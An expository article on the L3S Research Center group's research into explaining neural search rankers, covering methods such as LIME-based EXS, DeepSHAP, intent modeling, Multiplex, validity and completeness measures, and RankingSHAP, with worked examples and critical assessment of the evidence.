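# Explaining neural search rankers: the work of Avishek Anand's group at the L3S Research Center

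## The L3S group and what it means to explain a ranking

A search engine answers a query with an ordered list of documents. A ranking model, or ranker, determines the order. Rankers used to be short formulas that an engineer could read, but many are now neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why one page came first and another fortieth. Explainable information retrieval (information retrieval is the technical name for search) is the branch of computer science that tries to recover these reasons. Avishek Anand and changing co-authors at the L3S Research Center in Hannover, Germany, published some of its first papers in 2018. The group explained rankers in words, looked for the part of the input that is enough to reproduce a ranking, and later probed and attacked rankers built on the language model BERT.

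Anand explained the motive for this work in *Interpreting Search Engine Rankings* (2018), an article in the L3S Research Center's magazine. Search engines had come to depend on complex learned models that worked as black boxes, but research on explaining such models had dealt with images, translation and recommendations and very little with search. In their survey *Explainable Information Retrieval*, Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) add that a ranker can learn gender or ethnic bias from users' behavior, or rely on a shortcut in its training data that has nothing to do with relevance. Accuracy tests may miss both problems. In a 2022 talk at Delft with the same title, Anand described the worry as models being "right but for the wrong reasons".

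### The people and the funding

L3S is a joint institution of Leibniz Universität Hannover and Technische Universität Braunschweig. It began in 2001 as the Learning Lab Lower Saxony, later turned to studying the Web, and now has around 200 researchers and a stated mission of trustworthy AI, according to L3S Research Center's *Excellent Research Made in Lower Saxony*. Anand joined as a postdoctoral researcher in 2014 and became an assistant professor at the Hannover university in 2017. He has been an associate professor at Delft University of Technology since 2022, though L3S Research Center's *Prof. Dr. Avishek Anand* still lists him as a member. The work since then comes from both institutions. On the 2022 survey, for instance, Anand and Lijun Lyu give Delft addresses, and the other four authors, including Yumeng Wang and Jonas Wallat, give L3S addresses.

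Jaspreet Singh, also at L3S, co-wrote all three 2018 papers on explaining rankers. Others joined the work later, according to Anand's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Zeon Trevor Fernando joined in 2019 with a study of explanations drawn from inside neural rankers, Megha Khosla and Wallat in 2020, Jurek Leonhardt in 2021 with rankers designed to be interpretable, and Wang and Lyu in 2022 with attacks on BERT rankers.

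The earliest funding came from ALEXANDRIA, a European Research Council project for searching web archives, which Wolfgang Nejdl of L3S led from 2014 to 2019, according to TU Wien. Its objective, as listed in CORDIS, the EU's research database, does not mention explanation. Singh and Anand thank both ALEXANDRIA and an Amazon Research Award in a 2018 workshop paper, *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*. The Amazon award, titled "Interpretability of Neural Rankers", also supported *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP* (Fernando, Singh and Anand, 2019). Anand's TU Delft profile lists him as a visiting scholar in Amazon Search.

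The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded research on the subject itself through project AN 996/1-1, Interpretability of Retrieval Models (IREM). DFG's *IREM* lists the project's term as 2020 to 2025, while L3S Research Center's *IREM* lists it as April 2021 to March 2024. The grant helped pay for the survey and for Lyu's (2025) doctoral thesis at Delft, *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*. The proposal was to find out what intent trained rankers infer from a query, how they interpret context such as a user's profile and history, and which features matter for a given ranking. Intent and features became the group's main lines of work. There was less progress on context, at least by 2022, when the survey still listed explaining personalized results as an open question.

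### From a readable formula to BERT

A search engine can't run a computationally demanding model over its whole collection for each query, so it first fetches perhaps a thousand candidates using an index, which lists the documents containing each word. The ranker then gives each candidate a score for the query, and the engine sorts the candidates by score.

The classic ranker is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still the usual baseline. For a query q and a document d it adds up one term for each query word t:

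score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · tf(t, d) · (k + 1) / (tf(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / average length))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, idf(t) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection, |d| is the length of the document, and k and b are constants that an engineer sets. Each repetition of a query word adds less to the score than the one before, and a longer document scores lower for the same word counts. The score is a sum over query words, so the formula is enough to explain why document A beat document B for "rail strikes". Anyone can calculate how much of the gap came from each word.

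In learning to rank, engineers compute many numeric features for each pair of query and document (BM25 scores, counts of query words in the title, measures of a page's importance such as PageRank), and an algorithm learns from examples how to combine them. In the Microsoft data that Singh and Anand used, each pair has more than 130 features and a relevance label from 0 to 4. A specialist can understand most of the feature names but cannot follow the combination, which is typically hundreds of decision trees added together.

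Neural rankers work directly on the text. The L3S group did much of its testing on DRMM, an early neural ranker from 2016. DRMM uses word embeddings, which are vectors that place words of similar meaning close together. It compares each query word with every word of the document and counts how many of the similarities fall into each of several bands. A small neural network turns these histograms into a score, while a gating mechanism learns how much weight to give each query word. A document about walkouts can therefore score well for "strikes" without containing the word.

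BERT rerankers no longer have a histogram or a table of matches to inspect, because the query and the document enter the network as one sequence and every word's internal representation depends on all the other words in both. The old rules of thumb don't carry over either. Researchers have written many of them down as axioms, for example that of two equally long documents, the one with more occurrences of the query word should rank higher. Câmara and Hauff, whose results Anand and colleagues report, found that a BERT ranker did not conform to most of the axioms they tested but still clearly outperformed the classical and earlier neural models.

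Large language models are now used alongside BERT in the scoring stage, and the ranked documents often go to a language model instead of a person. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a language model writes its answer from documents that a search step supplies. According to L3S Research Center, an L3S team took third place in LiveRAG, a contest in this technique, in 2025.

### Why an order is harder to explain than a label

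Most methods for explaining machine learning were developed for classifiers. A classifier assigns one label, such as "spam", and the natural question is which parts of the input led to it. A ranking raises more questions. In *EXS*, a paper with Anand about a search system that displays explanations beside its results, Singh (2018) distinguishes three: why a document is relevant to the query, why it ranks above another document, and how the ranker interprets the query. If a search for "jaguar" returns only animals, a highlighted word in the top result explains little to a user who wanted the car. The problem is the ranker's interpretation of the query, which becomes visible only when the user looks across the list.

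A ranking is also hard to explain because it involves many decisions. Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, treat it as one decision for each pair of documents, so a list of k documents involves k(k − 1)/2 decisions, or 45 for ten results. Anand and colleagues point out that the reasons can differ within a list, since the same ranker may lift one document because it repeats the query words and the next because those words stand close together. An explanation simple enough to read may then fit only some of the list. The possible reasons also tend to occur together. A document close to the query in meaning usually shares words with it, so it is hard to tell whether the ranker responded to the meaning or to the shared words.

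Three terms sort both rankers and explanations, and they mean different things in the two uses.

| Term | Of a ranker | Of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | gives a score to one document at a time | accounts for the result of one document |
| Pairwise | predicts which of two documents should come first | accounts for one document standing above another |
| Listwise | learns from, or outputs, a whole ordered list | accounts for all the decisions in a list |

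For rankers, the terms "pairwise" and "listwise" often describe only the training. Singh and Anand's pairwise example, RankNet, learns by reducing the number of document pairs in the wrong order. Their listwise example, LambdaMART, learns by improving a quality measure for the entire list. Once trained, both score documents one by one. A user may therefore want a listwise explanation of a ranker that processes each document separately.

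Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one query, however many documents are ranked for it, while a global one is meant to hold for all queries. Almost all the group's work up to 2020 was post-hoc, meaning that it explained rankers that had already been trained. Singh and Anand justified this by arguing that models simple enough to be interpretable by design were less accurate. The survey also cites the opposing view of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models from the start because a post-hoc explanation often leaves it unclear how much of the model anyone has understood. Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021) moved partly towards this view by building interpretable rankers.

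Post-hoc methods also differ in how much access to the ranker they need. Model-introspective methods use its parameters and internal activations, while model-agnostic methods use only its inputs and outputs. Singh and Anand distinguish two kinds of model-agnostic access. Under weak agnosticism, the explainer can submit any query and document and receive a score, whereas under strong agnosticism it receives only the final ranking. According to the survey, most published methods assume weak agnosticism. However, an outsider who wants to audit a commercial search engine can normally get only the ranking.

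### Comparing two rankings

Many of these methods build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the ranker, and then have to show that the imitation is close. The group's usual yardstick is Kendall's tau (τ), which goes through all pairs of documents and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the ranker returns A, B, C, D and the surrogate returns A, C, B, D. Four documents make six pairs. The rankings agree on every pair except BC, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random orderings average 0. A τ of 0.5 means the rankings agree on three-quarters of the pairs, while a random ordering would, on average, agree on half.

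Tau also does not depend on where in the ranking a mistake occurs. If the surrogate had swapped A and B, at the top of the page where people look, the result would again have been 0.67. Singh and Anand therefore report a separate τ for the first ten results in their work on learning to rank.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and the merely convincing

τ measures fidelity, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the ranker's output. Faithfulness is a stronger property that requires the explanation to identify what the ranker actually used.

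A surrogate can reproduce a ranker's order exactly and still be wrong about how the ranker works. In an invented example, a ranker has learned from clicks to favor long pages. For the query "rail strikes", the longest pages happen to mention unions most often, so a surrogate that only counts the word "union" returns the same order, and its τ is 1. But replacing "union" with another word on every page would leave the ranker's order unchanged, which shows that the surrogate is wrong. Its explanation would still convince almost everyone, because a good ranker should look for unions here. Researchers call this quality plausibility, and it depends on what people expect, which may have little to do with the model.

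The literature does not distinguish "fidelity" from "faithfulness". Singh and Anand define fidelity as closeness between rankings and, in the same passage, call a close explanation "faithful". The survey also classes a comparison by τ as "faithfulness". Readers therefore have to check which test "faithfulness" refers to in each of these papers.

### What the 2022 survey found

Anand and colleagues searched five conference series for work published from 2018 to 2022, starting from a few early papers and following the literature forward. They found 68 papers that were at least partly relevant and discussed 32 in detail. Two of the three starting papers they name are by Singh and Anand, so the Hannover group's own work partly shaped its view of the field.

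The survey sorts evaluations into three classes. In human evaluation, people judge explanations or, better, try to do a task with their help. Fidelity-based evaluation compares the ranker's prediction with a second one, which may come from a surrogate, an altered document, or part of the input, as in the group's measures of validity and completeness. Reference-based evaluation compares the explanation with a known right answer. No such answer exists for a neural ranker, but researchers can test whether the method finds the right reasons on a transparent ranker such as BM25, where the true reasons for a ranking are known. Reasons written by human annotators are a poorer reference because they can show only that an explanation is plausible.

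Throughout the survey, Anand and colleagues complain that little of this evaluation was being done. They write that a surprising number of papers claim interpretability on the basis of a few examples. They also criticize their own group's work, noting that Singh and Anand had tested neither the quality of the explanations in EXS nor the fidelity of the surrogates behind them. The survey's overview of twelve post-hoc methods supports the complaint. Four were tested for faithfulness or sufficiency, and only one, from outside the group, was evaluated in a study of human users. Six of the twelve are the L3S group's own, including three of the four tested for faithfulness or sufficiency and two that rely on anecdotes and pictures as evidence.

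Explanations are hard to evaluate partly because checking one against the truth requires knowing what the ranker actually relies on, and a procedure that could establish this would already have solved the problem the explanation was for. Anand and colleagues regard fidelity and related measures as reasonable proxies in the meantime, but note that these measures do not show whether an explanation helps anyone, such as a developer looking for a bug or a user wondering why an obviously relevant document ranks below an irrelevant one.

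## Explaining a ranking through words

The group's first explanations of neural rankers were lists of words. Some lists contain the words in a document that raised or lowered its score. Others contain words that are not in the query, though the ranker behaves as if they were.

### LIME and the EXS search system

EXS looks like an ordinary search engine with an "Explain" button beside each result. Its explanations come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 to explain classifiers. To explain why a spam filter rejected an email, LIME makes many copies of the email, deletes random words from each, and runs the filter on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the filter's output from the words still present. If the probability of spam drops whenever "lottery" is missing, "lottery" gets a large weight.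 The weights are the explanation, and they need to hold only for texts close to the original email, so a linear model may be enough.

LIME needs a probability for every copy, whereas a ranker gives a score on no fixed scale. Singh got around this by comparing the score s of an altered document with the scores of the documents already in the list. EXS offers three conversions, in which s₁ is the score of the top document and sₖ the score of the document at rank k:

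| Conversion | Probability that the altered document is relevant |
|---|---|
| Top-k binary | 1 if s is above sₖ, otherwise 0 |
| Score-based | 1 − (s₁ − s) / s₁, or 1 if s is at least s₁ |
| Rank-based | 1 − (rank of the altered document) / k if s is above sₖ, otherwise 0 |

The choice of conversion affects what LIME can detect. Under the binary conversion, a document far above the cut-off may count as relevant in almost every copy, which leaves the linear model little to learn from. The score-based conversion also registers small changes, but it simplifies to s / s₁, so it makes sense only when scores are positive. Anand and colleagues report that LIRME, a method from outside the group, avoids the problem by fitting the linear model directly to the scores.

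EXS uses the same procedure to answer three questions. To show why a document is relevant, it makes 2,000 altered copies and plots the word weights as a bar chart. To show why document A ranks above document B, it moves the cut-off to B's score, so that a copy of A counts as relevant only if it still scores higher than B. To show how the ranker interprets the query, it explains every document in the top k and adds up each word's weights.

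Singh's demonstration used DRMM to rank Associated Press articles for "Rail Strikes". Across the list, "transport" and "union" were strong signs of relevance, while "also" and "for" counted against it. In the top article, "unrest" and "walkouts" helped and "jimmy" hurt. The words "railway" and "union" put it above another article Singh chose for comparison. According to Singh, deleting "jimmy" could therefore raise the top article's score. One more run of DRMM would have checked this, but the paper doesn't report one. "Rail Strikes" is the paper's only example.

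Polley and colleagues later compared EXS with their own system, ExDocS, in a user study that Anand and colleagues summarize. Users rated the two about equally for completeness and transparency but found ExDocS more interpretable. These ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. ExDocS reorders the results using interpretable features, which made the ranking worse, whereas EXS leaves the ranking unchanged. *Rank-LIME* (2022) objects that Singh and Anand did not explain the order of the whole list, and proposes a version of LIME that does.

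### DeepSHAP and the choice of a reference document

LIME treats the ranker as a black box. In 2019, Fernando and colleagues tried DeepSHAP, which uses the network's internal activations, and compared the words in its explanations with those in LIME's.

DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a ranker, the players are the words of a document. The Shapley value of word i is its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the words could join an empty document:

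φ(i) = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of words that excludes i. Here v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present, and n is the number of words. Suppose that an empty document scores 0, "rail" alone scores 2, "strikes" alone scores 4, and both together score 10. If "rail" is added first, it contributes 2 and "strikes" contributes 8. If "strikes" is added first, it contributes 4 and "rail" contributes 6. The averages are 4 for "rail" and 6 for "strikes", which add up to the full score of 10.

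Thirty different words form more than a billion sets, so DeepSHAP uses an approximation. It runs the network on the real document and on a reference input, compares the activations, and traces the difference in score back through the layers to the individual words. The result therefore explains why the document scored differently from the reference. For photographs the usual reference is a plain black image, but search engines have no obvious equivalent. Fernando and colleagues tried five candidates, keeping the query the same each time.

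They tested these on DRMM and two other neural rankers that compare every query word with every document word. MatchPyramid processes the resulting grid as an image, and PACRR-DRMM searches it for matching phrases. The tests used 50 queries marked as hard in the Robust04 news test collection, with the top three documents for each. On all three rankers, explanations from two different references mostly shared fewer than half their words. For the query "cult lifestyles" and an article about clashes at a Nigerian university, one reference gave words such as "style", "elite" and "saloon", and another gave "english", "college" and "buccaneers".

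Nobody knows the right words for these rankers, so Fernando and colleagues used LIME's words as a stand-in for the truth. The table gives the share of LIME's ten most important words that also appeared in DeepSHAP's top 50:

| Reference document | DRMM | MatchPyramid | PACRR-DRMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens outside the vocabulary | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.582 |
| Very common words | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.633 |
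| Words with a low query likelihood (generic for this query) | 0.894 | 0.765 | 0.643 |
| Random document from outside the top 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.621 |
| Random document from the bottom of the top 1,000 | 0.639 | 0.759 | 0.625 |

No single reference is best for all three rankers. The test is lenient, since 50 words cover much of a short article. It also ignores signs, so a word counts as a match even if LIME scores it in the document's favor and DeepSHAP scores it against.

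The study used LIME as the standard because its linear model predicted all three rankers with over 90% accuracy. However, the fit was closest, at 99%, for PACRR-DRMM, where DeepSHAP and LIME agreed least. Either DeepSHAP fails on this ranker or a close fit does not guarantee the right words, and the results do not show which. A close fit may even be easy to get, because almost any model will predict a score well if deleting a few random words hardly changes it. One clue is that extending DeepSHAP's list from 50 words to 100 for PACRR-DRMM recovered none of LIME's missing words. This ranker keeps only the strongest matches for each query word, so DeepSHAP may give the other words no credit.

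Work on newer models has not settled the choice of reference. In *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, Yüksel (2025) studied models that turn the query and the document into separate vectors and compare the two. Yüksel used integrated gradients, which also measures against a reference, and replaced first the query and then the document with padding tokens, the meaningless filler that brings texts to equal length. An earlier study of a BERT ranker had also used padding. But Yüksel examined only a small sample of queries and did not compare padding with any other reference, so its use is still a convention.

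### Intent modeling

In 2018 Singh and Anand instead explained a whole ranking with one list of words. They looked for words that, once added to the query, make a simple ranker return the same order as the black box. The expanded query then explains how the black box interpreted the original. The simple ranker counts how often each word of the expanded query occurs in a document and divides by the document's length, so a reader can follow every score.

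The search for words uses a preference matrix. Each row is a candidate word, and each column is a pair of documents ranked by the black box. Each cell holds the word's score in the higher-ranked document minus its score in the lower-ranked one, so a positive number means that the word supports the black box's order. To evaluate a set of words, the method adds up their rows and counts the columns with a positive total, which are the pairs that the set covers.

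In an invented example for the query "health hazards", "medicine" has the row (2, 1, 1, −1), "handle" has (1, −2, 1, −1) and "hazard" has (−1, 1, 0, 3):

| Words added to the query | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| medicine, handle | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| medicine, hazard | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

An extra word can therefore make an explanation worse. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Singh and Anand used a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the word that most increases the number of covered pairs, up to ten words. Here it would start with "medicine" and then add "hazard". The greedy method may miss the best set because adding a word can undo the coverage of pairs that other words had covered.

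The candidates are the 1,000 words that are most frequent in the retrieved documents relative to their overall frequency. Many of them merely occur alongside the words that matter. Singh and Anand filter the candidates by perturbation (altering documents and rescoring them), which is possible only when the black box's scores are available. They first replace each word with a meaningless token, which preserves the document's length, and keep the 500 words whose replacement lowers scores most. They then insert these words into documents that lack them and keep the 250 that raise scores most.

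A user mainly wants to understand the top ten results, which form 45 pairs. Singh and Anand suspected that a word list could fit so few pairs by chance, so they also sampled pairs from further down the ranking, for a total of 2,500 pairs.

### High fidelity with the wrong words

To check the words themselves, Singh and Anand used RM3-10, a ranker whose true explanation is known. It takes ten words from the top ten documents for a query, adds them to the query and ranks again, so those ten words are the explanation. The next table shows results on web pages from the ClueWeb09 collection, using only the ranking and not the scores. Local fidelity is Kendall's tau over the top ten documents, and global fidelity is tau over the top 1,000.

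| Pairs used | Correct words | Local fidelity | Global fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten only | 13% | 0.958 | 0.322 |
| Random | 33% | 0.701 | 0.511 |
| Random, favoring high ranks | 36% | 0.643 | 0.574 |
| Top ten, plus pairs of one high-ranked and one random document | 56% | 0.527 | 0.770 |
| Top ten, plus random pairs | 58% | 0.500 | 0.780 |

The explanation that reproduced the top ten almost perfectly had the fewest correct words. For the query "atypical squamous cells", the top-ten pairs produced "medicine", "fibroblast", "positive", "cytoplasm", "clear", "different" and "damage", but only "fibroblast" was one of RM3-10's words. With the additional pairs, four of the six words were correct ("atypical", "cell", "spindle" and "genotype"). With 1,000 candidates and only 45 pairs, many word lists can reproduce the order, and nothing in the selection favours the true one.

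The correct words also do not guarantee a high τ. RM3-10 accounts for how common a word is in the whole collection, which the simple ranker ignores, so the two may order documents differently even with the same words. Local fidelity was therefore a poor guide to correctness in both directions. Global fidelity was a much better guide, since it rises with the share of correct words in every row of the table. A surrogate should therefore be tested on document pairs from well beyond the results it is meant to explain.

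The trade-off did not appear on a ranker that takes its extra words from word embeddings. There, the top-ten pairs alone gave low local fidelity (0.311) and almost no correct words (0.1%). Combining high-ranked and random documents raised these figures to 0.551 and 75%.

DESM is a harder case because it mixes exact word matches with the similarity between a query vector and a document vector. It adds no words to the query, so Singh and Anand counted the words closest to the query vector as correct, which is an assumption about how DESM works. With the best choice of pairs, 32% of the words were correct when the method used only the ranking, and 55% when it could also filter candidates using DESM's scores. Local fidelity fell from 0.284 to 0.189, so the simple ranker ordered only about 59% of the top-ten pairs the same way as DESM.

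For DRMM there is no list of true words, so Singh and Anand could only interpret their method's output. For "fidel castro" it found "havana", "domestic", "cuba", "invest", "intestine", "real" and "medical". For "afghanistan flag" it found "US" and "official", where DESM's list had "flagpole" and "banner". Singh and Anand attributed this to DRMM's training on Robust04, which they described as news from 2004, when Castro's health and the American war in Afghanistan were in the headlines. This explanation is plausible but wrong, because only the Robust04 evaluation dates from 2004. The articles are from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, so DRMM cannot have learned about either event from those articles. The words came from the ClueWeb09 pages it was ranking.

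The expanded query can also show why one document ranks above another, by breaking down both scores word by word. In the Castro example, "intestine" was more prominent in the second document than in the fifth. The comparison works only for pairs that the simple ranker and the black box put in the same order, so at a local fidelity of 0.5, a quarter of the pairs have no explanation.

All these figures come from the 2018 preprint, not the version published in 2020 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The experiments changed between the two. Anand and colleagues say the published experiments cover RM3, DESM, DRMM and another neural ranker, use Robust04 instead of ClueWeb09, and show high fidelity.

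### Combining several simple rankers

A single word-counting ranker cannot imitate a neural ranker that responds to meaning. In *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers*, Lyu and Anand (2023) continued the work from Hannover and Delft with three simple rankers. One counts words, another gives more weight to words in early paragraphs, and the third measures the similarity of word embeddings. Their method, Multiplex, builds a preference matrix for each ranker and searches for one set of words that works across all three. It replaces the greedy selection with an approximate optimization that chooses all the words together. For the ambiguous query "bobcat", the list covers the animal, hunting, a basketball team and a machinery maker.

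On ClueWeb09, Multiplex explained 87% to 88% of all pairs among the top 100 documents for DRMM and two BERT-based models, while the greedy method of 2018 explained 57% to 63%. These results are not comparable, because Multiplex counts a pair as explained if any one of its three rankers orders it correctly. Three rankers that ordered pairs independently at random would explain 87.5% of them, while the greedy method's single ranker would explain 50% by chance. Multiplex's rankers are not independent, so their chance level is probably lower than 87.5%, but the paper does not report it. The added words also contributed little, since the three rankers already explained 81% to 82% of the pairs with the original query.

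Another of Lyu and Anand's experiments is better evidence because it tests the black box directly. They inserted the explanation words into a low-ranked document and ran the neural ranker again. Multiplex's words moved the document up further than those of the competing methods, so the neural rankers respond to them. The experiment does not show whether the same words produced the original order, and Lyu and Anand concede that fidelity may not reflect a model's real logic.

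Researchers can now compare these methods in one Python library, *ir_explain* (Saha, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which comes from the Indian Statistical Institute and Delft and includes EXS, intent modeling and Multiplex. Saha and colleagues tried EXS on a passage about daily life in Thailand and on a nearly identical version in which, for instance, "several persons" had become "multiple persons". Only three of the ten explanation words were the same, counting "represent" and "represents" as one word, and "important" changed from helping the passage to hurting it. This is a single example, and part of the difference may come from LIME's random deletions. A second run on the unchanged passage would have shown whether it did.

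For the same query, intent modeling produced an expanded query that closely reproduced the ranking of TCT-ColBERT, a neural ranker, but contained "6.00", "put", "though" and "vast" as well as "thai" and "life". Saha and colleagues object that such words explain nothing to a user. The selection may have picked these words by chance, as with most of the words that the top-ten pairs produced for RM3-10, or TCT-ColBERT may really respond to them. Inserting "6.00" into other passages and rescoring them would help to show which is true.

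## Finding the part of the input that suffices

Some learning-to-rank models take mostly numbers as input, such as link counts and PageRank, so a list of words cannot explain them. For these models, the L3S group looked for a small set of features that is enough to reproduce the ranking. The group later applied the same idea to text, using sentences instead of features.

### Imitating a ranker with readable features

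In their 2018 workshop paper, Singh and Anand tried to imitate a black-box ranker using features that a person can understand. The black box learned from 5,000 of the 30,000 queries in the Microsoft data, using every feature. It then ranked the documents for other queries, and Singh and Anand trained decision trees on those rankings instead of on human judgments. The top five documents for a query got the highest label, the next five the second highest, and so on down to zero. Some trees used all the features, while others used only 24 that are easy to understand, ranging from whether the query words occur in the document to TF-IDF scores, which weight a word's count by its rarity.

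The table gives the highest τ between imitator and black box over ten amounts of training data, from 100 to 15,000 queries:

| Black box | Imitator's features | τ, all documents | τ, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (RankNet) | all | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Pairwise (RankNet) | 24 readable | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Listwise (LambdaMART) | all | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Listwise (LambdaMART) | 24 readable | 0.44 | 0.16 |

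These figures do not support the claim in the abstract that in certain settings it is possible to learn "a faithful interpretable ranker". With readable features, the best imitator put about 73% of document pairs in the same order as the black box. In the listwise ranker's top ten, the share was 58%, compared with 50% for a random order. The close imitations needed all the features, not just the readable ones, which defeats the purpose of building an interpretable ranker. Singh and Anand themselves conclude that the readable features performed poorly, and they did not go on to derive explanations from the trees.

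However, the readable imitator was nearly as accurate as the black-box pairwise ranker, with about 55% of its top ten documents relevant, compared with 56% for the original. Two rankers can be about equally good at finding relevant documents and still order them quite differently, so similar accuracy is no evidence that one explains the other.

### Validity and completeness

A global imitator has to make do with the same 24 features for every query. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, looked instead for a few features that account for the ranking of a single query. They did not train a surrogate. They masked some of the features, ran the black box again and compared the new ranking with the original:

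validity = τ(ranking from the chosen features alone, original ranking)

completeness = −τ(ranking from all the other features, original ranking)

Both measures range from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The minus sign is there because, if an explanation is complete, the ranker should not be able to reproduce its ranking from the rest of the input.

An explanation can be valid without being complete. For example, a hypothetical ranker adds up three features: BM25, a second text-matching score that closely follows BM25, and a small bonus for links.

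| Document | BM25 | Second text score | Link bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

BM25 alone gives the order A, B, C, D, so its validity is 1. But the ranker still returns A, B, C, D without BM25, because the second text score can replace it. The completeness of BM25 is therefore −1, the worst possible value. If the explanation contains both text scores, only the link bonus remains. It gives the order C, A, D, B, whose τ with the original order is 0, so completeness rises to 0.

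A valid explanation therefore does not show that the ranker ignores the features missing from the explanation. For example, if another feature closely tracks gender, a set of features without gender may perfectly reproduce a hiring system's ranking even if the system uses gender. Singh and colleagues still searched only for valid sets, because a complete set has to include every correlated feature and soon becomes too long to read.

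### The greedy-cover search

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from 100, so Singh and colleagues used a greedy search. It builds a preference matrix like the one in intent modeling, with features in place of words:

1. Sample pairs of documents from the original ranking.
2. For each unused feature, run the ranker with the features chosen so far plus this one. For each pair, take the score of the document that originally ranked higher, subtract the score of the other, and multiply by the number of ranks between them.
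3. Add up the results over all pairs and choose the feature with the largest total.
4. Drop the pairs that the chosen features now order correctly. Repeat with the remaining pairs until the set is full or no pairs remain.

The last step prevents the search from collecting features that all do the same job. Suppose BM25 is already in the set and orders pairs 1 to 3 correctly:

| Feature to add | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Total, all pairs | Total, pair 4 only |
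|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second text score | 6 | 5 | 5 | −2 | 14 | −2 |
| PageRank | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

A plain greedy search would add the second text score, which only widens already positive margins. Greedy-cover uses only pair 4 and adds PageRank. The most successful variant, greedy-cover-ε, drops a pair only when its margin is above average, so barely correct pairs still count. All versions treat a covered pair as permanently covered, although a later feature can undo that coverage.

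Singh and colleagues compared the search with SHAP, a practical way to estimate Shapley values. They applied SHAP to the top document and kept the five features with the highest values. The table shows averages on MQ2008, a dataset with 46 features:

| Method | Features | Validity, pointwise | Validity, pairwise | Validity, listwise | Completeness, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5 | 0.062 | 0.237 | 0.041 | −0.718 |
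| SHAP | 5 | 0.131 | 0.381 | 0.124 | −0.517 |
| Greedy-cover-ε | 5 | 0.299 | 0.616 | 0.361 | −0.623 |
| Brute force | 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | not reported |

Query 18328 shows why greedy-cover-ε does better than SHAP. For the pairwise ranker, SHAP selected five text-matching scores, three of them BM25 scores for different parts of the page, with a validity of 0.27. Greedy-cover-ε selected four text-matching scores and PageRank, and these five features together reproduced the whole ranking, for a validity of 1.00. SHAP had explained the top document's high score rather than the order of the list.

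With 46 features there are only 15,180 sets of three, few enough to try them all by brute force, and the best was both shorter and far more valid than the set the greedy method chose. Some of this advantage may be luck, since a few of 15,180 sets will reproduce a short ranked list by accident. High validity therefore doesn't show that the ranker relies on the features in a set, and intent modeling had the same problem with its word lists.

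The low completeness for the pairwise ranker shows how much its features overlap. The five chosen features kept about 81% of document pairs in their original order, and so did the other 41 features. Removing five random features instead left 86% of pairs in order. Many different sets may therefore suffice, and there is no good reason to call one of them the explanation. On the Microsoft data, which has 136 features, no greedy variant found five features with a validity above 0.11, and even the best set of three reached only about 0.3.

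### Inputs unlike the training data

Both measures depend on running the ranker with masked features, but the ranker was trained on complete data. Its output for a document with 41 of its 46 features masked may be arbitrary. Low validity can therefore mean either that the chosen features are insufficient or that the ranker behaves oddly on incomplete input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) lists this among the known problems of tests that remove features. Singh and colleagues do not specify what value replaces a masked feature. The choice matters because zero, for example, is a real value for many features, and a decision tree would treat it as one.

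*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024), which continues the work from Amsterdam and Delft, replaces masked feature values with values from real training documents and averages over many such replacements. Every document in the list gets the same replacement value, so the documents don't differ in a masked feature. Each value is realistic, but the combination of values may be impossible, such as a high BM25 score for a title that contains none of the query words.

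### How much each feature matters

Heuss and colleagues also object to choosing a subset at all, because it hides how much each feature matters. They imagine two systems that rank job candidates by skills, experience, grades, university and whether they meet the job requirements. The fair system uses the university only to convert grades from different scales. The biased one also cuts the scores of one university's graduates by 30% and waives the job requirements for graduates of another. An explanation limited to two features would probably name university and job requirements for both systems. An auditor needs to know how much weight each system gives the university to tell them apart.

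RankingSHAP measures this weight with Shapley values. The value of a set of features is the τ between the original ranking and the ranking the model produces when only those features are unmasked. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to reproducing the order. In one test, every candidate met the job requirements, so meeting them could not affect the order. RankingSHAP gave this feature almost no weight, while ordinary SHAP, which explains each candidate's score separately, treated it as important. When one candidate came from the penalized university, only RankingSHAP gave the university more weight than in a typical search.

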